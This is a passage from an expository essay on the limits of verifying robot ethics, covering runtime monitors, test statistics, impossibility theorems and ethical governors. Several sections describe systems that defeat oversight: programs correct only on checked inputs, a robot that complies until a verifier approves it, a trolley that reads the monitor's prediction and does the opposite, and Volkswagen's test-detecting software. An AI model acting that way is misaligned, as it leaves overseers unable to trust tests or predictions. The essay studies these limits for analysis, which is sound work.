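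A last result concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage and approve it if everything they see is correct. For every such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that behave correctly on exactly the inputs being checked and break the rule on all others, so the verifier approves every program. The construction requires knowing in advance which inputs the verifier will check, and it works only against a verifier that examines behaviour alone. An observer who also read the code could notice that the program treats a short list of inputs differently from the rest.

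## Can an observer tell by watching the robot as well?

An observer who also watches the robot learns what the program leaves open, such as the current value of the trolley's `moves` counter. In runtime verification, a tool called a monitor reads a running system's events one by one and checks them against a formal rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which automatically examines every possible run of a system in advance. A monitor examines only the current run, so an observer can use one even without a reliable model of the system.

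A robot's run has no set end, but the record of it is always finite. The monitors in Bollig's lecture notes therefore have three possible outputs. "True" means that the run will satisfy the rule however it continues, "false" means that it will break the rule however it continues, and "?" means that both outcomes are still possible.

### What a finite record can settle

The rule "never disclose what a patient has said in confidence" is a safety property. If the care robot gives away a secret on its fortieth day, the record of those forty days proves the breach, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. In general, a rule P is a safety property if every stream of interactions that breaks it has a finite beginning that already makes the breach certain. With $L_P$ again standing for the set of streams that satisfy P:

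$$\tau \notin L_P \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning } u \text{ of } \tau \text{ has } uv \notin L_P \text{ for every continuation } v$$

An observer can see the robot break this rule but cannot confirm that it never will. After ten years without a disclosure, the robot may still disclose something tomorrow. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) concludes that a monitor for a safety property can report only a violation or an inconclusive result, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains that no finite record can establish a property that holds only over infinite runs. A monitor can, however, confirm compliance with a rule that has an end date. If the rule is to disclose nothing during the first thousand cycles, the monitor can output "true" once those cycles have passed without a disclosure.

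For a liveness property, no finite record can prove a breach, because every record has some continuation that satisfies the rule:

$$\text{for every finite } u \text{ there is a continuation } v \text{ with } uv \in L_P$$

The duty to register with an authority at some point is a liveness property, which a monitor can at least confirm once the robot has registered. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out that many liveness properties can't even be confirmed. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. The system may still acknowledge an open request, and if it has acknowledged every request so far, it may fail to acknowledge the next one, so a monitor for this rule outputs "?" forever.

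The wording of a rule therefore determines what an observer can learn by watching:

| Rule for the care robot | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can a finite record prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose a confidence | Yes | No |
| Register with the authority at some point | No | Yes |
| Answer every call for help eventually | No | No |
| Answer every call for help within five minutes | Yes | No |
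| Disclose nothing during the first thousand cycles | Yes | Yes |

A code of ethics is likely to contain rules of several of these types. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of infinite runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad and colleagues proved this again in a different way and checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. So an observer can always split a code into a part whose breaches can be detected in finite time and a part that no finite record can show to have been broken.

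Bollig calls a rule monitorable if every possible record has some continuation that would lead to a final verdict. The rule against disclosure is monitorable because the robot could disclose something at any moment, which would settle the question. But if the robot never does, the monitor outputs "?" for as long as the robot runs, so a rule can be monitorable without the monitor ever reaching a verdict.

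An observer can do better by combining the record with knowledge of the program. In Bollig's definition, a monitor outputs "true" if the rule holds in every run of the system that is consistent with what the observer has seen. For example, if the rule is that the trolley must not turn onto the side track again before its next service, an observer who only watches has to wait for the service to confirm compliance. An observer who has also read the toy controller can confirm it as soon as `moves` reaches 3, because the program never selects a turn after that. Bollig shows how to construct such monitors automatically when the system is a finite automaton and the rule is a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. No algorithm can do the same for every robot with unlimited memory, because a robot may be complying only until a background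 computation ends.

The observer may also be unable to see everything the robot does. Bollig describes a system in which an error leaves no trace that the observer can see, so faulty and faultless runs look the same forever. If a care robot passed on secrets over a channel that the observer could not read, the observer would never find out by watching. In another of Bollig's examples, the error always shows eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

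Even an observer who detects a breach immediately may be too late to prevent it. For example, the observer can't confirm a breach of the rule "never turn onto a track where people are working" until the robot turns. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, called it "far too popular" to build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and rely on runtime verification to flag anything bad that it does or is about to do. Fisher wanted engineers to also verify how and why the system makes its decisions.

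### What a thousand clean trials show

Where watching cannot give certainty, it can still give a number. Suppose an observer puts a robot through $n$ independent dilemma trials, and in each of them the robot has the same unknown probability $p$ of choosing the option that the observer condemns. The probability that it gets through all the trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $U$ on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

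$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 trials without a failure, $U$ is about 0.3%. If the robot failed more often than that, fewer than one in twenty series of 1,000 trials would be free of failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, uses the same formula and gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the formula to software that reads invoices and bank statements, reports that a bound below 0.1% requires about 2,995 failure-free trials.

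If 10,000 robots each met one such dilemma a year, a failure rate at the 0.3% bound would mean 30 wrong choices a year. Ruling out rarer failures soon takes an impractical number of trials. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) put the death rate on American roads at roughly one per 100 million miles, and estimated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

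The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the thousand trials consist of 20 trolley scenes, each repeated 50 times with slightly different lighting. If the lighting never affects the choice, the observer has effectively carried out only 20 trials, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 0.3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly warns against treating invoices that share a supplier's template as independent cases.

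The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as an average over one distribution of environments, from which the testers draw their trials at random. A thousand trials without a failure in daylight therefore give no bound on failures in fog. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define the relevant conditions very narrowly. Their example is a self-driving car running one version of the software at urban junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. They count a different speed range as a separate set of conditions, and they acknowledge that even within one set, independence holds only approximately.

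This restriction is especially a problem for dilemmas. Few robots will meet a real dilemma in ordinary service, so the observer has to stage the trials, and it is hard to know whether staged dilemmas resemble real ones.

Internal states can also differ between trials and daily use. Suppose technicians service the toy trolley before every trial, which resets `moves` to 0. With working sensors, the trolley chooses the track with fewer people in all of a thousand trials. In daily use, it makes the opposite choice in the fourth such emergency after a service. Resetting the trolley made the trials independent, but it also kept the trolley from reaching the internal state that causes the fault.

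The observer also has to count failures correctly. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can either allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. If it makes the car brake and nobody gets hurt, braking may still have been unnecessary, so somebody must work out what would have happened otherwise. They found that failure records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log of dilemma trials should likewise distinguish a trolley that wrongly turned from one that wrongly kept straight.

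### A verdict on one instruction

The limits on monitoring and testing arise because an observer cannot see the future or try every situation. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann removed both difficulties by considering an observer who has full live access to both robots in an interaction and wants a verdict on a single action. Their Theorem 2 states that no practical device can give even this observer the right verdict in every case.

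The action in their model is a message. One robot "targets" another by sending it an instruction meant to influence what the receiver does next. The verdict is about the instruction, whether or not the receiver obeys it.

The model includes a fixed list of exceptional situations, the H-list, which could contain trolley emergencies. An algorithm can determine whether a situation is on the list. In each listed situation, the receiver could take an action that the observer prefers or one that the observer does not. The sender's program must then compute its instruction only from the receiver's program, internal state and situation, not from the sender's own internal state or surroundings.

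For a situation on this list, the P-module therefore needs four inputs: the sender's program $X$, the receiver's program $Y$, the receiver's internal state $q$ and the receiver's situation $Z$.

$$\mathrm{Mod}(X, Y, q, Z) = \text{yes or no}$$

An answer of "yes" means that the instruction from $X$ to $Y$ satisfies the property P. The module is not given this instruction, so it has to work out which instruction $X$ will send. It must answer correctly for every pair of valid programs.

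The theorem applies to P if the list contains a situation $Z^*$ in which sending one instruction always satisfies P and sending another always breaks it. This must hold whatever the two robots' programs and internal states, so the observer has to have ranked both options beforehand. In the paper's trolley case, suppose the brakes have failed, with one person on the left-hand track and five on the right. The observer considers it ethical to tell the trolley "go left" and unethical to tell it "go right".

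### Two identical trolleys at a junction

Assume that somebody has built a P-module for this observer. A programmer can then take the program of any existing robot and change the part that deals with situation $Z^*$:

```
program A, when sending an instruction to robot B in situation Z*:

   if B's program is no longer than A's then
      answer := Mod(B, B, internal state of B, Z*)
      if answer = yes then  send "go right"
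      else                  send "go left"
   else
      send whatever the original program would send
```

A asks the module whether a robot with B's program would act ethically if it sent an instruction to B. A then sends the unethical instruction if the module predicts the ethical one, and the ethical instruction if it predicts the unethical one. For most choices of B, this behaviour is merely odd, because the module's prediction is about B's program, which differs from A's.

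A problem arises when two robots running program A meet. Trolley 2's brakes have failed and it is heading for the junction, and trolley 1 is close enough to send it an instruction. The observer wants to know whether that instruction will be ethical. Both trolleys run A, so the observer calls $\mathrm{Mod}(A, A, q_2, Z^*)$, where $q_2$ is the internal state of trolley 2.

Trolley 1 now runs its own program. It checks that the other trolley's program is not longer than its own, which holds because the two are identical, and calls the module with B replaced by A. This call is also $\mathrm{Mod}(A, A, q_2, Z^*)$. The module is deterministic and receives the same inputs as in the observer's call, so the trolley and the observer get the same answer.

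If the answer is "yes", the observer expects an ethical instruction, but trolley 1 sends "go right", towards the five people. If the answer is "no", the observer expects an unethical instruction, but trolley 1 sends "go left". The module is wrong in both cases, so no module can be right about every robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also assume that each command a robot could carry out has some chance of being selected whenever it applies, so such an encounter can occur.

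The construction resembles the halting proof, except that trolley 1 does not receive its own text as input but reads it from its twin.

The restriction on exceptional situations is essential to this argument. If trolley 1's instruction could also depend on its own internal state and surroundings, the observer would have to give these to the module too. The trolley's question about an imaginary sender might then differ from the observer's question about trolley 1, so the answers could differ without contradiction.

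### Why the proof needs neither unlimited memory nor algorithms

Program A reads one other program, calls the module once and sends one of two stored messages. The condition on length ensures that A never has to store a program longer than itself. Unlike the robot in Theorem 1, A runs no background computation that could need ever more memory.

The module must also be small enough for a robot to use. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call a P-module feasible if its running time and memory stay within limits set by the size of its inputs. They prove in Theorem 2 that no feasible P-module is always right. For robots with limited memory, the theorem doesn't rule out a correct module that needs far more time or memory than a robot could spare. If robots have no memory limit, the same proof shows that no P-module is always right, feasible or not.

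The argument requires only that the module answer in finite time and always give the same answer to the same inputs, so Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann allow it to be an oracle, a black box that may do things no algorithm can. An observer could use an oracle for the halting problem to determine whether the robot in Theorem 1 will ever switch to forbidden actions, but the oracle would not help with trolley 1. A committee of experts would also fail if it always gave consistent answers and the trolley could obtain them before it acted.

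An observer with the program, the internal state and the situation can ordinarily predict one action by working through the code. To predict trolley 1, a module that used this method would have to run program A up to the point where A calls the module. It would then have to run the module on the same inputs, which would mean running program A again, and so on without end. The module would still correctly predict any ordinary robot whose program does not call it.

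The theorem implies that every module is wrong about some robot, though not necessarily the same robot for each module. Program A does the opposite of what the module it calls predicts. A second module could predict A correctly by looking up the first module's answer and reversing it, but somebody could then write a new program that calls the second module and does the opposite of what it predicts.

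### An observer who tests the robot first

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen considered a verifier that gives a verdict on a robot's whole future after testing it. The verifier has the robot's complete program. In each round of testing, it chooses a situation that could occur in the robot's surroundings and records the robot's response. After finitely many rounds, it stops and answers "yes" if the robot will always satisfy P and "no" otherwise. The robot has access to the verifier's progress and verdict.

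Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove in their Theorem 2 that no such verifier is always right, for any property that is non-trivial and regular in the sense of their first theorem. The proof uses a robot that obeys the rule unless a verifier finishes its test and answers "yes", after which the robot breaks the rule. They build this robot as in their first theorem, except that the verifier's approval triggers the switch instead of the end of a computation.

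If the verifier tests this robot and answers "yes", the robot then breaks the rule, so the verdict was wrong. If the verifier answers "no", the verdict is also wrong. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen require that a verifier which answers "no" after one test would have answered "no" after any other test it could have chosen. So no test would have led to approval, and the robot would never have broken the rule.

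Without the requirement, the second half of the proof would fail. The verifier might answer "no" after the test it happened to choose, although it would have answered "yes" after another. The robot would then receive approval and misbehave in some possible run, so "no" would be correct.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit that this requirement is "quite strong", but consider it necessary for a reliable verifier. It follows from what they ask of a perfect one. Whether a robot obeys a rule in all its possible runs does not depend on the choice of test, so a verifier that is always right must give the same answer after every test. Real testers do not meet this standard. In a road test, a tester may find a fault at one junction that they would have missed at another, and their "no" is still correct.

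Reading the program would not help a perfect verifier either. This robot will break the rule if and only if the verifier approves the robot. The verifier could see this in the program, but the model allows it to answer only "yes" or "no", and either answer would be wrong. A mistaken "yes" is more serious because it sets off the misconduct, whereas the robot goes on obeying the rule after a mistaken "no".

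### Do these theorems rule out ethical governors?

An ethical governor is a component that checks a robot's actions against ethical rules before the robot carries them out. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concluded from Theorem 2 that observers cannot in general rely on one. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen went further in 2022 and wrote that their results rule out ethical governors that keep robots from acting unethically while they run.

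This conclusion depends on what a governor has to do. In 2021 van Leeuwen and Wiedermann described a governor as a means of verifying that the interactions of given robots will always be ethical. A device that did this for all robots would be a P-module, and Theorem 2 would apply to it. But the usual kind of governor receives the robot's proposed action as an input, so it does not have to predict what the robot will choose.

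For the two trolleys, the governor's task is easy. It receives the instruction and the situation, and has to determine whether sending that instruction in that situation is ethical:

$$\mathrm{Gov}(\text{"go left"}, Z^*) = \text{yes}, \qquad \mathrm{Gov}(\text{"go right"}, Z^*) = \text{no}$$

The theorem assumes that "go left" satisfies P and "go right" breaks it, whatever the robots' programs and states, so a governor needs only a two-entry table to check these messages. If trolley 1 has such a governor between its planning and its acting, the trolley may still call the P-module and choose "go right", but the governor then blocks the message or replaces it with "go left".

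Trolley 1 could falsify the P-module's prediction by choosing differently, but it cannot falsify the governor's verdict this way. Even if it consults the governor while still planning, it receives only the verdict that "go right" is unethical, and a verdict on an option remains true whichever option the robot chooses.

An instruction that trolley 1 has already sent is just as easy to judge, because trolley 1 can no longer change it. The observer needs only a record of the message and the situation, and a standard to judge them by. The verdict may come too late to stop the message, but there might still be time to warn trolley 2. A governor has the advantage of judging the instruction after the robot has chosen it and before anyone receives it.

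Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's account of the P-module blurs this difference. In one example, the observer calls the module to judge the specific instruction a robot is about to send. In the formal definition, the module receives the programs and states and has to reconstruct the instruction from them. The impossibility proof works only for the formal version.

The same confusion affects some of their practical advice. They suggest designers avoid rules that leave room for "meaningful alternative opinions", and give the rules of chess as a model. Clear rules help an observer judge a move, but a badly written chess program can still make an illegal one, and the observer can't tell from the rules beforehand whether it will. An arbiter deals with this by checking each move as the program proposes it.

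Engineers already use this division of labour. Salako and Muhammad describe a design for self-driving cars, called Doer/Checker/Fallback, in which one channel proposes manoeuvres and another checks them. The checker can approve a proposal, reject it or switch to a fallback that minimises risk. It doesn't have to predict what every possible driving program would propose.

The remaining conclusion is that no feasible device can correctly predict, for every robot the model allows, whether its next instruction will be ethical. The theorems do not show that a governor must misjudge the actions a robot proposes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and finds that rule-based checkers can give strong guarantees only if their criteria, their estimates of the current state and their assumptions about physics fit the task. If fog hides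 five people from the trolley's sensors, a governor that relies on the same sensors will approve a fatal manoeuvre.

A governor also needs the power to start actions, not just block them. It can enforce "never disclose a confidence" by stopping every message that would disclose one. But a robot can break the rule "report every health risk to the nurse" by proposing nothing, so to enforce that rule the governor would have to send the report itself.

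## Do the impossibility proofs apply to real robots?

The proofs of 2014, 2021 and 2022 each assume that at least one of three facts about real robots doesn't hold. Every robot on sale has a fixed amount of memory, its observer can say "I don't know", and hardly any manufacturer programs a robot to defy the people who check it.

### Finite memory

Two weeks after Englert and colleagues released their paper, Mike James objected on the programming website I Programmer that the question is decidable for programs with bounded memory. He was right. What a deterministic machine does next depends only on its configuration, meaning everything in its memory, including its place in the program. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ configurations, so if it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it must return to an earlier configuration and then repeat the same steps forever. An observer can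 therefore find out whether it ever stops by running it for $2^n$ steps.

A robot also receives sensor readings, so a configuration can have many successors. The observer starts with the robot's first internal state, tries every possible reading, and repeats this for each new state that results until no more appear. In the toy trolley controller, if the sensors count at most 15 people on each track, there are 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 possible readings. The counter `moves` can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are 2,048 combinations of reading and counter value, and a laptop can quickly check them all for a forbidden action.

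With fixed memory, the robot that complies until a background computation ends is no longer a counterexample, because the computation must stop, repeat itself or run out of memory. The same is true of the railway controller, which can simulate the program B only while the simulation fits in memory. Using an outside computer doesn't change this in principle, because that computer is finite too. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann claim only that their first theorem shows what kind of limit an observer may be approaching.

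The best reply to James is a matter of size. A machine with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 configurations. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and

$$2^{8192} \approx 10^{2466}$$

A computer that examined a billion billion configurations a second would need more than $10^{2440}$ years to get through them.

But this number alone does not show that checking is hard, because an observer need not visit every configuration. The argument that the toy controller never turns onto the busier track took one line, and adding a kilobyte of map data to the trolley's memory would not make it longer. To show that checking is hard, one would have to show that no general shortcut exists.

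### Why there is no general shortcut

A finite version of the halting proof does this. Suppose that a checker H(p, x, t) always determines correctly whether program p, started on input x, stops within t steps, and that it always needs fewer than half of those t steps to answer. Fix a large t and write:

```
program q, with input p:
   if H(p, p, t) = "stops in time"  then loop for ever
   else                                  halt
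```

When q is run on its own text, H returns an answer with at least half the time left. If the answer is that q will stop in time, q loops forever, and if the answer is that it won't, q halts well before the deadline. H is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take at least about half as long as the program itself would. This argument uses a finite deadline, and q needs only enough memory to run H. So even for finite robots, no method of predicting whether a background computation will end by a given time can always be both correct and much faster than waiting.

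Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains the usual distinction between tractable and intractable problems. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is intractable if the number of steps must grow faster than any such power, for instance as $2^n$.

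Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects similar results about verification. For example, checking a finite system against a temporal logic formula is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of $n$, and computer scientists widely believe that the hardest of these problems have no efficient solution. Großmann uses such results to argue that nobody can guarantee in general that an AI system will stay within the limits people set for it, but adds that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

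With finite memory, the check is therefore possible in principle but sometimes far too slow. A regulator faced with a hard case is no better off than if the check were impossible. But a manufacturer can make a slow check quick by simplifying the robot, which is a good reason to take James's objection seriously.

### The cost of working out what is right

Stenseke applied complexity theory to ethics itself, starting with the example of choosing from a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be disgusting together, so finding the best salad means comparing combinations. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second.

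A care robot could face the same problem with 30 requests from patients in one night. A sedative and a walk may each be good for a patient, but not one after the other. If the robot can evaluate a billion sets of requests a second, checking every possible set will take about a second for 30 requests, 13 days for 50 and more than 37,000 years for 70. It could instead grant every request that is good on its own, which takes only one pass through the list, but it may then take a sedated patient for a walk.

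Stenseke examined problems posed by three families of moral theory, which judge conduct by outcomes, duties or character. Most of the problems were intractable, and some were undecidable. The sources of difficulty included combinations of actions, uncertain causes, other agents' strategies and the need to learn. Stenseke concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers must trade off the quality of a decision against the computation it requires.

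How hard it is to judge a finished plan depends on the moral standard. A plan of 20 steps, with three possible actions at each step, is one of about 3.5 billion possible plans. If the standard is a list of forbidden actions, the observer can check the plan with 20 look-ups. If the standard is the best outcome the robot could have reached, the observer has to know whether any other plan would have ended better. In general, answering that question is as hard as planning itself, which is PSPACE-complete. If a critic shows the observer a better plan, the observer can quickly confirm that the robot's plan was not the best, but confirming that it was the best means ruling out all the others.

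These results concern the difficulty of judging which action is best, and they do little to show that a robot's actions are unpredictable. A robot that must act within a tenth of a second cannot solve an intractable problem either, so its program has to contain some shortcut. An observer who knows the program, the internal state and the sensor readings can run the same shortcut and get the same action, but may be unable to determine whether that action was the best one available.

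### Every robot, or the robot at hand?

A licensing authority has to judge only the products that manufacturers submit, and an impossibility theorem about all programs doesn't rule out judging a particular one. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's 2021 model doesn't cover this limited task. They assume that every valid program runs on at least one robot in the group, and they require the observer to be ready for robots with any valid program to arrive at any time.

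Suppose instead that a port admits only twelve models of driverless trolley and has the code of each. If none of them runs the contrary program from the proof of Theorem 2, the proof's encounter between two trolleys running that program never happens there. An observer who has correctly analysed all twelve models has a method that gives the right answer for every trolley in the port.

One reply is that the list won't stay at twelve. Manufacturers issue updates, owners tamper with their machines, and somebody like the villain at the railway switch may submit a program designed to be hard to analyse. The question must be answered again after each change, and no single method can answer it for every program that might be added.

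But the port can also decide what kinds of program it will accept. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann come close to this in their conclusion, suggesting that people who want to verify robots should "limit the extent of the programs that are allowed". Elsewhere they defend letting programmers combine program parts freely. They say the programming framework would otherwise not be universal enough, and that systematic verification would be difficult in any case. That defence is weak. A less universal language is often easier to verify, because programmers can't use it to write the programs that cause the trouble.

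### How rare are the hard programs?

A question counts as undecidable even if the best method fails only on bizarre programs that nobody would write. Mathematicians have therefore asked how often a method for the halting problem has to fail. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) studied one standard type of Turing machine in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They showed that the halting problem is tractable on a set of programs that, for large enough $n$, includes more than 99% of all programs with $n$ states.

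The proof is less encouraging. The tape of these machines has a left-hand end, and in nearly all large programs the head soon falls off it. A warm-up exercise in the paper finds another easy group, the programs in which no instruction leads to the halt state. With two symbols, a program with $n$ states has $2n$ instructions, and each leads to one of $n$ ordinary states or to the halt state. The share of programs that never mention halting is therefore

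$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%$$

An observer can quickly see that these programs never halt. But engineers don't choose a robot's program at random, so a method that is right about almost all random programs may still be useless for the ones they write.

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) shows how to compute a waiting time for a random program of $N$ bits, after which the chance that a program still running will ever halt is below any chosen level, such as one in a thousand. The calculation requires choosing a probability distribution over running times beforehand. The paper also proves that running times above roughly $2^N$ steps are rare. For a one-kilobyte program, that threshold is about $10^{2466}$ steps.

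Whether hard programs count as rare also depends on how people write programs down. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if its undecidability can be confined to a part with density zero, one whose share of all cases shrinks to nothing as the cases get larger. But suppose a programming language ignores everything after an end mark, so that programmers can add comments there. Texts that begin with a given 20-bit program, including its end mark, then make up about one in a million of all longer texts, whatever their length, so a hard program need not become rarer as texts get longer. Englert and colleagues noted that even the choice between UTF-8 and UTF-16, two common ways of storing text, makes an exponential difference.

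For robots, the programs that matter are those that people have reason to write. An observer who deals with honest engineers may never see a program deliberately made hard to analyse. The railway guard cannot rely on this, because even if his method gets only a few programs wrong, his suspect would choose one of them.

### An observer who may say "I don't know"

The second theorem of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann depends on their rule that the P-module may not answer "I don't know". Without this rule, the module could give that answer in the example of the two identical trolleys at the junction. Trolley 1 sends "go right" only if the module answers "yes", so it would then send "go left", which is the ethical instruction. The module's answer would not be false, and an observer who knew it could work out that the instruction would be ethical. The module could not correctly answer "yes", because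 that would make the trolley send "go right".

The verifier in the 2022 report can avoid a wrong answer in the same way. The robot in that report obeys the rule until the verifier approves the robot, so if the verifier answers "I don't know", the robot keeps obeying.

Computer scientists call an analysis sound if it never approves a program that breaks the rule, and incomplete if it fails to approve some programs that keep it. A common way to build a sound analysis is to track a range guaranteed to contain each variable's value, instead of the value itself. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory, called abstract interpretation, in the 1970s.

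The toy controller's maintenance rule shows how this works. The trolley must not use the switch a fourth time before its next service, so `moves` must never exceed 3. The analysis starts with the range 0 to 0. In one cycle, the trolley may or may not turn, so the range becomes 0 to 1, and after two more cycles it is 0 to 3. The program turns the trolley only when `moves` is below 3, so the counter can never go from 3 to 4. The range therefore stays at 0 to 3 however many cycles follow, and a few passes through the program are enough to show that the rule holds in infinitely many possible runs.

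The same analysis cannot verify an equally simple rule, "never turn onto a track where the sensors count at least as many people as ahead". At the line where the trolley turns, the analysis records only that `ahead` is between 1 and 15 and `side` is between 0 and 14. Those ranges allow five people ahead and ten on the side track. The program's condition `side < ahead` excludes this combination, but separate ranges cannot express that. The analysis therefore returns "I don't know", even though the controller obeys the rule. A more detailed analysis that also tracks the difference between the two counts would verify that it does.

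Soundness alone is not enough, since a tool that always answers "I don't know" is sound. A tool's usefulness depends on how many good robots it can approve. The theorems imply that it can't approve all of them, but they put no limit on how well it can do with the programs engineers actually write. A manufacturer whose robot isn't approved can also rewrite the program in a form the tool can analyze.

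In an emergency such as brake failure, there is no time to rewrite the program, and someone must decide whether to intervene. This is the best argument for requiring the module to answer yes or no. However, a supervisor can intervene whenever the module answers "I don't know". This policy will sometimes stop a robot that was about to do the right thing, but it doesn't require anyone to make a false claim about what the robot would have done.

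### The paradox of predictability

Trolley 1 also has to find out what the observer's module predicts about it. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of agent more than fifty years before the 2021 report. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with self-defeating predictions. For example, an insurance agent rejects a driver with a terrible record. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and has none.

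The usual remedy is to keep the prediction secret, but Scriven argued that this may not be enough. Suppose someone wants above all to do what the predictor does not expect, has all the predictor's information, and can work out in time what it implies. If it implied that this person would choose option A, they would work that out and choose something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none, so the predictor cannot derive a correct prediction from it, even in secret.

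Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. Both sides need enough capacity to finish their calculations, and how much each needs depends on how much the other has. Let $p$ be the amount of calculation available to the predictor and $a$ the amount available to the person who wants to avoid prediction. Scriven needs a pair of amounts that is enough for both at once, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that such a pair exists. It certainly doesn't if each side can succeed only by going through the other's entire calculation and then doing at least one more step:

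$$p \geq a + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a \geq p + 1$$

These conditions contradict each other. The prediction is correct if the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, but a predictor that does not finish can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson accepted the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but they denied that any one avoider is unpredictable for every predictor. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's Theorem 2 (2021) also proves only the weaker kind of claim, but they treat the hidden premise more carefully than Scriven did. They suppose that there is a module that is always right and that robots have the resources to use, and they conclude that no such module exists. Lewis and Richardson thought Scriven's argument should likewise have ended by rejecting the premise.

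Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, took the race out of the problem. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper by a fixed time. The other party then sees the slip and chooses the opposite number. With P for the prediction and A for the action, a correct prediction requires $P = A$, but the other party's rule is $A = \text{not-}P$. Together they give

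$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution. No amount of speed or knowledge helps the predictor, and the other party needs neither free will nor intelligence, because a simple electronic device can reverse a signal.

The outcome is still determined. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer, everybody, including the predictor, knows that the other party will choose 1. But the predictor can't write down that prediction without making it false. An imaginary observer outside the universe could predict the choice correctly, because its prediction would have no effect on anything. Rummens and Cuypers concluded that the difficulty arises because a prediction made inside the world is itself an event with consequences. In many cases the consequences are negligible. An astronomer's calculations exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but they don't spoil a forecast of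 its orbit.

### Larger, faster and silent observers

An observer with a far larger computer can escape Theorem 2 if the robot has no access to that computer. Suppose a module needs a whole data centre and trolley 1 has only its on-board processor. The trolley can't run the module, so it can't use the module's prediction to do the opposite. The module can then work through the trolley's program for the relevant cycle and report the instruction correctly. If somebody connects the trolley to the data centre by radio so that it receives the prediction before it acts, the contradiction returns, because the computer's size helps the observer only by preventing the trolley from getting the prediction.

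Speed helps in a similar way. If the trolley has to reconstruct the prediction for itself, a faster observer may finish first. Rummens and Cuypers object that such an observer may succeed just by waiting until the other party can no longer react, which makes the idea of prediction rather meaningless. For safety, though, a very short warning can be enough. Suppose that trolley 1 acts every 100 milliseconds and can't change its instruction in the last 20. An observer who reads the instruction during those 20 milliseconds is hardly predicting anything, but may still have time to block the radio message, as an ethical governor would.

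Silence protects the observer only if the module, or at least some of the information that the module uses, is also kept secret. The reason is the one Scriven gave. If trolley 1 has a copy of the module and the same inputs, it will get the same answer without being told.

It might seem that a module could protect itself by tossing a coin, since the 2021 theorem covers only deterministic modules. Suppose that, for the two trolleys, a randomised module answers "yes" with probability $r$ each time anyone calls it. Trolley 1 calls it and does the opposite of the answer it gets. The observer makes a separate call, and is right only if the two answers differ. The probability of this is

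$$2r(1-r) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so against this trolley the module does no better than a fair coin.

Keeping the result from a robot is even harder when an authority certifies robots, because an approved robot goes into service. The robot in the 2022 proof needs to detect that it has passed, and it could do so by registering that it is carrying passengers and no longer driving round a test track. Volkswagen exploited a similar difference between testing and ordinary use. In 2015, it admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them.

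### What the theorems still rule out

A software company cannot truthfully advertise a tool that correctly determines, for any robot program written in a general-purpose language, whether the robot will obey a given rule forever. The railway proposition of Englert and colleagues and the first theorems of 2021 and 2022 prove that no such tool can exist for robots with unlimited memory. For real robots, such a tool is possible in principle, but on some programs it would take far too long to be useful. These results do not rule out proving that one particular robot is safe, or building a tool that sometimes withholds approval.

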